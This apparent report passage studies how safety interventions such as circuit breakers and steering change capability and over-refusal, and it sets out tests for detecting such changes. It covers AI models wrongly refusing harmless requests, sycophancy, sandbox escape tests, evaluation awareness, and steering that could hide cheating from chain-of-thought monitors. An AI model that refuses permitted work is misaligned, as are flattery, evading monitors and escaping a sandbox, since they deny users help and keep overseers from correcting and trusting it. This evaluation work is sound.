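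An interruption does not always end the task, because an agent that produces a refusal or a line of nonsense may retry the step, and a reasoning model may detect its own mistake. Recovery rates therefore matter as much as interruption rates. With an interruption rate of 0.5 per cent per step, 63 per cent of 200-step tasks would stop if agents never recovered, but 9.5 per cent would stop if they recovered from nine interruptions in ten.

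Wrong interruptions are also unlikely to be independent, since over-refusal depends on the subject and wording of a request. Suppose they still affect 0.5 per cent of steps overall, but all fall in one task in ten, where they affect 5 per cent of steps. Almost every task in that tenth is interrupted and no other task is, so the overall share of tasks interrupted falls from 63 to 10 per cent. The average user is better off, but the tasks in that tenth may nearly all belong to the same people, such as a security team, who would find the agent useless. A second attempt at one of their tasks would almost always fail too, whereas it would succeed 37 per cent of the time if interruptions were independent.

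Interruptions can also cluster within a task if one refusal in the agent's history makes the next more likely. If refusals come in runs of five, a new run starts at only about 0.1 per cent of steps, and about 18 per cent of 200-step tasks would be interrupted. Each of those tasks would have several refusals in a row, which makes recovery harder.

Interruptions are also easier to miss when they cluster. A developer might test five tasks of 200 steps each, or 1,000 steps in all. If each step has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of interruption, the chance of seeing none is under 1 per cent. If the interruptions all fall in one task in ten, that chance rises to 59 per cent. When interruptions cluster, the number of separate tasks, and of separate kinds of task, matters far more than the number of steps.

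Some of these failures would be detectable in the activations of a model with circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues found that when a circuit breaker is triggered, the activations change direction sharply and their norm often increases greatly. They suggest using a probe to detect this and stop the answer with a clear message. Evaluators could use the same signal to count how often circuit breakers are triggered during harmless agent tasks, including cases where the agent recovers and the final result looks normal.

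### From small chat models to frontier reasoning models

Most of the evidence on retrained models comes from chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A frontier model in 2026 is likely to be much larger, to reason at length before it answers and to use tools. The results on larger models don't show that side effects shrink as models grow, even though a larger residual stream has more dimensions, which could reduce interference between different signals.

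RMU lowered MMLU scores by twice as many points on Yi-34B as on the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, circuit breakers increased over-refusal on PHTest more on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model than on Llama-3-8B. One steering rule lowered the MMLU score of Llama-3.3-70B by 16 points and that of Qwen3.6-27B by less than one. The models in each pair differ in family as well as size, so none of the pairs shows that larger models regress more. They do show that a good result on a small model does not guarantee a good result on a larger one.

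Steering settings don't transfer reliably, even between models of the same size. Raj found that steering changed behaviour most at layers between 35 and 52 per cent of the way through Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but between 63 and 70 per cent of the way through Qwen2.5. A developer who copied the layer from one model to another could get a weaker effect and different side effects. Raj also cautions that the trade-off may differ in larger models and in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

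A reasoning model that considers whether a request is dangerous may write about the danger in its chain of thought before giving a harmless answer. Circuit breakers or a probe might not distinguish the activations on that passage from those of a harmful answer. The usual retain sets consist of conversations and encyclopedia articles with few long deliberations like this, so the retain loss does little to protect them directly. This problem is plausible but has not been shown for circuit breakers. Lu and colleagues' two small reasoning models rarely refused harmless prompts after circuit-breaker training. That is some evidence against the problem, but the training also gave the models little protection and may not have worked.

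Among the experiments compared here, only those two models provide direct capability results for circuit breakers on reasoning models, and AIME and GPQA were too small to settle whether the models had lost capability. Epifantsev and colleagues also used a model that can reason before answering, Qwen3-8B, but turned that mode off. Yuan and colleagues included DeepSeek-R1, which refused the fewest harmless prompts of their four models, but they didn't retrain or steer it.

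Yunis and colleagues found that circuit breakers made Mistral wrongly refuse more permitted mathematics and programming tasks only when the model had first been fine-tuned on those tasks. Testing a model before its final training can therefore miss regressions in the version that customers will use.

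## Tests a frontier developer would add

Companies that release frontier models already check for some of the losses that the research papers could have missed. They test many more harmless requests than the papers do, in several languages, and they also test much longer tasks. But both OpenAI and Anthropic have shipped changes that made their products worse in ways their own tests did not detect. A developer planning to ship circuit breakers, LAT, RMU or steering can learn from these published tests and failures.

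### Refusals of harmless requests in release tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the test report published with the model in July, gives refusal rates for harmless requests on sensitive subjects across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested its models both without a system prompt and with the one used on Claude.ai.

| Harmless requests refused (%) | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Fable 5 |
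|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 0.59 ± 0.05 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| Claude.ai prompt | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 1.54 ± 0.10 | 0.49 ± 0.07 |

The margins indicate roughly how large the test was, assuming the answers are independent. If the margins are 95 per cent intervals, the rates without a system prompt for Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 each come from about 80,000 to 90,000 answers. If they are standard errors, each rate comes from a little over 20,000. For an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported a rate of 0.08 ± 0.09 per cent, so the margin was larger than the rate. Narrowing that margin to Opus 5's 0.02 would take about 20 times as many answers.

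Opus 5 refused about five times as often with the Claude.ai system prompt as with no system prompt. Part of the difference may come from extended reasoning, which is always on in the Claude.ai test but only sometimes on in the other. A developer still has to test an intervention with the system prompt customers will get, because the refusal rate can be much lower without one.

Fable 5 has the lowest refusal rate without a system prompt, but separate classifiers also blocked many of its users' requests. Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 exclude production safeguards such as these, and its figures for Fable 5 presumably do too. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the classifiers blocked so much harmless biology that Anthropic reduced biology blocks by about 85 per cent two months after release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives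 with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that early testing of Fable 5.2 showed about 55 per cent fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. A model can evidently do almost perfectly on a general set of harmless requests while the product still blocks harmless requests from biologists.

### Coding, long tasks and factual accuracy

The Opus 5 card also covers software engineering, long documents, web research, computer use, legal and office work, health questions, and several multilingual tests. It has no separate section on instruction-following, though most of the longer tasks depend on it.

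Anthropic's tests of factual accuracy measure false claims as well as correct answers. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made slightly more false factual claims, and it sometimes gave a confident answer when it was unsure. A steering vector that makes a model less hesitant could also increase both correct answers and false claims, and a test that counts only correct answers would show this as an improvement.

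The conversation tests are much less precise than the single-request tests. In child-safety conversations, Opus 5 behaved appropriately 86 ± 4 per cent of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 89 ± 3 per cent of the time. These results can't show whether the newer model is worse.

Tests of agents have shown trade-offs between safety and helpfulness. Anthropic found that, on security-related tasks in its programming tool Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Claude Opus 5.5 showed the opposite pattern. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, when tested without the production safeguards it helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model compared, and refused malicious ones least often. The card also reports that Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests in the standard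 tests, so a developer needs both kinds of test.

### Regressions that developers' own tests missed

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before release, the company tested the model's mathematics, coding, chat, personality and safety, asked experts to talk to it, and tried it with a small number of users.

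The model scored well, and the users who tried it liked it. Some experts felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. It began to withdraw the update four days later. Its early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. One change rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which can favour agreeable answers.

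Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs in the software and hardware that run its models. From 5 August 2025, one bug sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. After an unrelated change, the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. A second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third could discard the most probable next token, only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

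Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture the decline that users were reporting. The company says that it relied too heavily on noisy tests, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Very few requests were affected at first, too. If a bug spoiled 0.8 per cent of answers, it would spoil about ten of the 1,319 answers on a test the size of GSM8K, too few to detect reliably without pairing.

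The first bug affected some customers more than others. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong server, and their later messages tended to go to the same server. An average over all requests would have understated how bad the service was for some users.

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another was meant to clear old reasoning once from a session idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The bug passed code review, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff.

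The third change was an instruction limiting the length of the model's messages. Several weeks of internal testing found no regression, so Anthropic released it on 16 April. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3 per cent drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. A drop on one of many tests may be chance, but that is less likely when two models show the same drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to the Claude Code system prompt, and has promised a longer trial period and gradual release for any change that might make the model less capable.

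These changes show that a larger set of tests can still omit the behaviour that changed, understate a problem that affects few users by averaging over all users, or be too imprecise to detect a small loss. None of the changes was a representation-level intervention, so they don't show how much such an intervention reduces capability.

### Public evidence of use by frontier developers

Anthropic and Google have described using probes in production. There is much less evidence that a frontier developer has changed a released model's activations, but Anthropic announced plans that could have involved doing so. The original system card for Fable 5, quoted by Willison (2026), described hidden safeguards against using the model to develop competing frontier models. These safeguards would limit the model's effectiveness through methods such as prompt changes, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient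 fine-tuning, which trains a small number of additional weights.

The wording doesn't show which method Anthropic used, because parameter-efficient fine-tuning could also mean ordinary training on example answers, with no target for the activations. The purpose was also different. Anthropic wanted to make the model less useful for certain requests, whereas circuit breakers and the other safety methods are supposed to preserve its usefulness.

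Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected these safeguards to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. At that rate, a random sample of 500 requests would have only a 14 per cent chance of including an affected request. Researchers objected strongly to the secrecy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as revised on 11 June, two days after the original, describes a safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model instead.

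In research described in the same card, Anthropic steered Mythos 5 to learn how awareness of being graded affected its behaviour, and separately suppressed its internal signs of knowing it was being tested. These experiments show that a frontier developer can steer its largest models, but not that it does so in the models it serves to customers.

None of this is evidence that a frontier developer has released a model trained with circuit breakers, LAT or RMU, but it doesn't rule that out either, because companies disclose little about their final training. The Opus 5 card, for example, says only that fine-tuning aimed to make the model's behaviour match Anthropic's published values, so outsiders can't tell from it whether any part of the training loss acted on activations.

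### Three versions of the same model

The tests a developer would add for a representation-level method are inferred here from these failures and from the gaps in the research papers. They do not describe any company's procedure.

The developer would start with one checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, and make three versions. Version A gets no additional safety training, version B gets a comparable amount of ordinary safety training, and version C gets the representation-level intervention. All three answer the same questions. Comparing C with A shows the change in capability that customers would notice, and comparing C with B shows whether the intervention harms capability more than the training it might replace.

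The right version B depends on the method. For LAT, the developer can set the perturbation to zero, which leaves refusal training. For circuit breakers and RMU, the developer can train version B to give ordinary refusals to the same harmful requests, for the same number of steps. Leaving out L_change doesn't work because the modified model starts with the same activations as the original, so L_keep starts at zero and the weights never change. For steering, the developer can use a random vector of the same length, which shows how much of the capability loss comes from disturbing the activations at all.

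Versions B and C should also give similar protection against misuse, since weaker safety training usually damages a model less. If the developer can't match them exactly, it can train each version at several strengths and compare their curves of capability against protection.

The test needs more than one copy of version C, each trained with a different random seed, because results for LAT varied so much between seeds. A frontier developer can't train a whole model several times, but it may be able to repeat a short final stage. For example, Zou and colleagues needed only 150 training steps for circuit breakers.

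Before looking at any results, the developer should set the largest acceptable loss for each ability and keep some tests out of the tuning process. It should then repeat the most sensitive tests after every later training stage and run the full set on the final weights. OpenAI's sycophancy update shows why testing each change separately isn't enough. Later training could also weaken the protection, so an apparent recovery in capability might only mean that the intervention had stopped working.

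### How many harmless requests to test

A low refusal rate takes a large sample to measure. Let p₁ be the refusal rate before the intervention and p₂ the rate after it. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, with separate requests for each model, the number of requests per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

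For a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, this gives

n = 7.84 × 0.002995 / 0.001² ≈ 23,500.

| Refusals before (%) | Refusals after (%) | Requests needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 6.2 | 390 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 4,700 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 23,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 78,000 |

The first row is the rise that Zou and colleagues found for Llama-3, so their 500 requests were enough to detect it. The same sample would be nearly useless for a model that originally refuses 0.1 per cent of requests. That model would probably refuse one request or none, and a modified version with twice the refusal rate would still have a 37 per cent chance of refusing none. With 500 requests per model, the modified model's refusal rate would have to reach about 1.8 per cent for the test to detect the rise reliably.

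In a service that receives a million harmless requests a day, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the refusal rate means 1,000 more daily refusals. For an agent that takes 200 steps per task, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent per step increases the share of interrupted tasks from 18 to 33 per cent, if refusals are independent.

Giving both models the same requests reduces the number needed. If f is the share of requests that exactly one of the models refuses, the number is about

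n = 7.84 · f / (p₂ − p₁)².

Suppose the original model refuses 0.1 per cent of requests, and the modified model refuses the same ones plus one more in every 1,000. Then f, the share of requests that only one of the models refuses, is 0.1 per cent, and the developer needs about 7,800 requests. If the modified model instead answers half of the requests that the original refused, but refuses enough others to bring its refusal rate to 0.2 per cent, both f and the number of requests needed double. If the two models never refuse the same request, pairing doesn't reduce the number needed.

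A developer usually wants to rule out a rise in the rate. If the true rate stays at 0.1 per cent after the intervention, about 15,700 separate requests per model would give an 80 per cent chance of showing that any rise is below 0.1 percentage points.

The automatic judge also has to be very accurate. If it wrongly labels one helpful answer in 1,000 as a refusal, the measured rates become roughly 0.2 and 0.3 per cent, and the number of answers needed rises from 23,500 to about 39,000. People can correct most of these errors by reading only the answers the judge flags. Among 23,500 answers with a refusal rate of 0.2 per cent, those would be about 47 true refusals and 23 false ones. People also have to read a random sample of the other answers to find refusals the judge missed.

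### Requests from specialists

A general sample contains few requests from biologists, security engineers, doctors or criminal lawyers. These people have good reasons to ask about pathogens, intrusions, overdoses and violent crime, so an intervention is most likely to affect them. A developer would collect a separate set of harmless requests for each field. If the starting refusal rate in a field is 1 per cent, detecting a rise to 2 per cent takes about 2,300 requests per model if the models' answers are not paired by request.

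Anthropic has done something similar for security work. For the Opus 5 card, it sampled traffic on security topics from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to select the purely defensive sessions, such as those fixing known vulnerabilities or responding to an incident. Opus 5's safeguards blocked significantly less in these sessions than Fable 5's did. Real sessions are better evidence than invented prompts because they include the code, earlier messages and odd wording that customers send.

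The way a developer selects test requests can also introduce errors. In a related test of requests to find vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged. Such a sample leaves out harmless requests that the probes don't flag, though a model with circuit breakers might still mishandle them. A developer should therefore add requests chosen in other ways, such as those from customers who state their profession.

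Experts in each field would also have to decide in advance which requests count as harmless. After the August changes, Fable 5 still blocked virology and toxicology as a matter of policy. Refusing a virologist is therefore an intended loss of usefulness, but refusing a student who asks how vaccines work is a mistake. A refusal rate that counts both kinds of refusal together can't show whether the intervention is working badly or the policy is strict.

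The same experts should read complete answers, because an answer can become less useful without turning into a refusal.

### Long tasks with tools

Agents are usually measured by the share of tasks they complete. This share can stay high even when an intervention causes errors because, as Anthropic has remarked, Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If an intervention makes an agent produce nonsense at one step and the agent recovers by trying again, the task still counts as a success, but the customer waits longer and pays for more tokens.

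For each task, a developer would record the final result and the number of steps, tokens, failed tool calls and refusals, because these counts can change before the completion rate does. The developer should also record how often an agent recovers after a refusal.

Long tasks are expensive to run, but large sets are feasible. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios that gave it a chance to escape a weakened sandbox. If both versions of a model attempted 1,800 ordinary tasks and 10 per cent of the outcomes differed between them, the minimum detectable difference in completion rate would be about 2.1 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for 100 tasks. The tasks should come from many different projects, since results from a single codebase would be weak evidence about performance in others.

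### Blind preference tests

In a blind preference test, people compare answers from the original and modified models without knowing which is which. They can notice problems that no benchmark measures, such as padding, a colder tone or a missed instruction. If the modified model's answers win 48 per cent of comparisons instead of 50, detecting the difference takes about 4,900 comparisons, not counting ties.

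Ordinary users and experts should both judge the comparisons, because they notice different faults. A lawyer may see that an answer omits an important exception, while a general reader may prefer the same answer because it is shorter. Some comparisons should cover whole conversations, since a steered model may not become repetitive until after several turns.

Preference tests can reward sycophancy. The users in OpenAI's trial liked the sycophantic model, so a preference test would probably have favoured it too. A developer should treat preference results as evidence about how pleasant and clear the answers are, and test accuracy, honesty and sycophancy separately. It should also decide beforehand what to do if users prefer a model that experts distrust. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when the user trial looks good.

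### A limited release on real traffic

A limited release can reveal problems with kinds of requests that nobody thought to test. The developer gives the modified model to a small, randomly chosen group of users and compares them with a group that still has the original. It should assign models by user rather than by request, so that nobody switches models in the middle of a conversation.

Requests from one user tend to resemble each other, which increases the number needed. If each user sends m requests and the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them is r, the required number grows by a factor of

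1 + (m − 1) · r.

With ten requests per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the required sample rises from 23,500 to about 44,700 requests per group, or about 4,500 users. A large company could collect that quickly, but it should still run the trial for longer because weekday and weekend requests differ and some customers use a product only once a month.

A developer would record refusals, rephrased requests, abandoned tasks, complaints and switches to another model, each broken down by language and type of work where privacy rules allow. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to investigate, so a developer should arrange in advance for users to share examples of poor answers.

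The developer also needs a rule for stopping the release and a quick way to restore the old model. A limited release can't replace the earlier tests, because Anthropic's 2025 bugs reached users even though it released changes to small groups first. But it can limit how many people are affected while the developer checks for problems.

Evaluation awareness is another reason to use real traffic. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. An intervention on activations might change this suspicion as a side effect. A safety or refusal score could then change for reasons mostly unrelated to how the model treats customers.

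### Speed, batching and quantisation

A model with retrained weights usually takes no more compute to run than the original. If training used adapters, as it does for circuit breakers, the developer can merge them into the original weights before release.

Adding a fixed steering vector takes negligible computation. For a model with 70 billion weights and a residual stream of 8,192 dimensions, processing one token takes roughly 140 billion operations, and adding the vector takes 8,192. The vector occupies about 16 kilobytes. But production software is fast partly because it combines many operations into one step, and interrupting that step to change an activation could take far more time than the addition itself. A developer has to measure the delay on the real system, including for the slowest 1 per cent of requests.

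Batching creates a further risk. A server processes many requests together, and some may need steering while others don't. With hᵢ for the activation in request i, the program has to compute

hᵢ + αᵢv,

with αᵢ = 0 for every request that should stay unchanged. If the software assigns a strength to the wrong request, it steers a stranger's harmless question. To check for this, the developer can run the same prompts alone and in mixed batches of many sizes, then compare the next-token probabilities. Small numerical differences are normal, but steering should not leak from one request to another. Anthropic's compiler bug, which appeared only at certain batch sizes, shows why one size isn't enough.

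Servers also store intermediate results from earlier parts of a conversation to avoid recomputing them. If steering was on when the server stored them, a later request that uses them is partly steered even if the vector is now off. So the server has to store results separately for each steering setting, which uses more memory and saves less time.

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to make the model smaller and faster. Suppose the possible values of each weight are 0.008 apart after rounding, and safety training changes each weight by 0.002. On average, rounding removes the change in three weights out of four and enlarges it in the fourth. The overall effect may survive, but with added noise. If the activations are quantised too, an intervention that makes some of them unusually large can widen the spacing between possible values, so the others are stored less precisely.

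Both protection and capability could differ between the version tested in research and the version customers use. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and one of its 2025 bugs came from two parts of a program using different numerical precision. A developer in that position would have to repeat the key tests on every combination of hardware and precision it uses to serve customers.

### Written reasoning as a source of warnings

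Reasoning models write out their thinking, and developers check it for signs of deception or other misconduct, usually with the help of another model. Changing a model's activations could make this text less useful. If steering suppresses thoughts about cheating but leaves the tendency to cheat, the model would cheat as often but write about it less. The developer would see fewer warnings and might mistake that for an improvement.

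After an intervention, a developer could rerun the chain-of-thought monitorability tests in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which assess how well an observer can use a model's written reasoning to judge what it is doing. The card gives two reasons to do this. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as denser than that of earlier models and somewhat harder to interpret, so even a small further loss of clarity may matter. It also found that steering against awareness of grading changed how the model communicated in coding tasks.

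A direct test would use tasks in which the developer can establish misconduct without reading the model's reasoning, for example by checking whether the model edited a file it had no permission to change. A monitor would read the reasoning from the original and modified models, with the same false alarm rate for both, and the developer would compare the share of real misconduct it detects in each. If that share falls from 80 to 60 per cent while the rate of misconduct stays constant, the intervention has hidden a quarter of the cases the monitor used to detect.

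Testing whether a method makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor requires enough cases of misconduct to count, and well-behaved models produce few. One substitute is to put a misleading hint into a question and, when the model's answer follows the hint, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Because such hints are artificial, the result shows whether the reasoning has become less complete, but not how much less effective monitoring would be in real use.

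### What a first paper can reasonably test

University researchers can't run many of these tests. They have no live product, few specialists to judge answers, and no access to the weights of the largest commercial models. A first paper also only needs to show that a method deserves further work. If every new idea needed 1,800 agent tasks and a limited release before publication, only a few companies could publish, and a result on one company's model might still not apply to another's.

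Zou and colleagues released the modified weights, so other researchers could check their work. Outsiders found the high refusal rate on borderline prompts within weeks. They couldn't have done the same for an intervention that a company tested privately and described in one sentence of a system card.

The small sample size is harder to excuse, because WildChat contains far more than 500 conversations and an 8-billion-parameter model could probably answer 23,500 short requests in a few hours on a single data-centre GPU. Publishing the result for every question would take almost no effort and would allow paired comparisons. Researchers could also train a second or third copy and keep at least one set of borderline prompts out of both training and tuning. Any group that can train the model could take these steps, and a developer would learn much earlier whether the more expensive tests are worth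 running.
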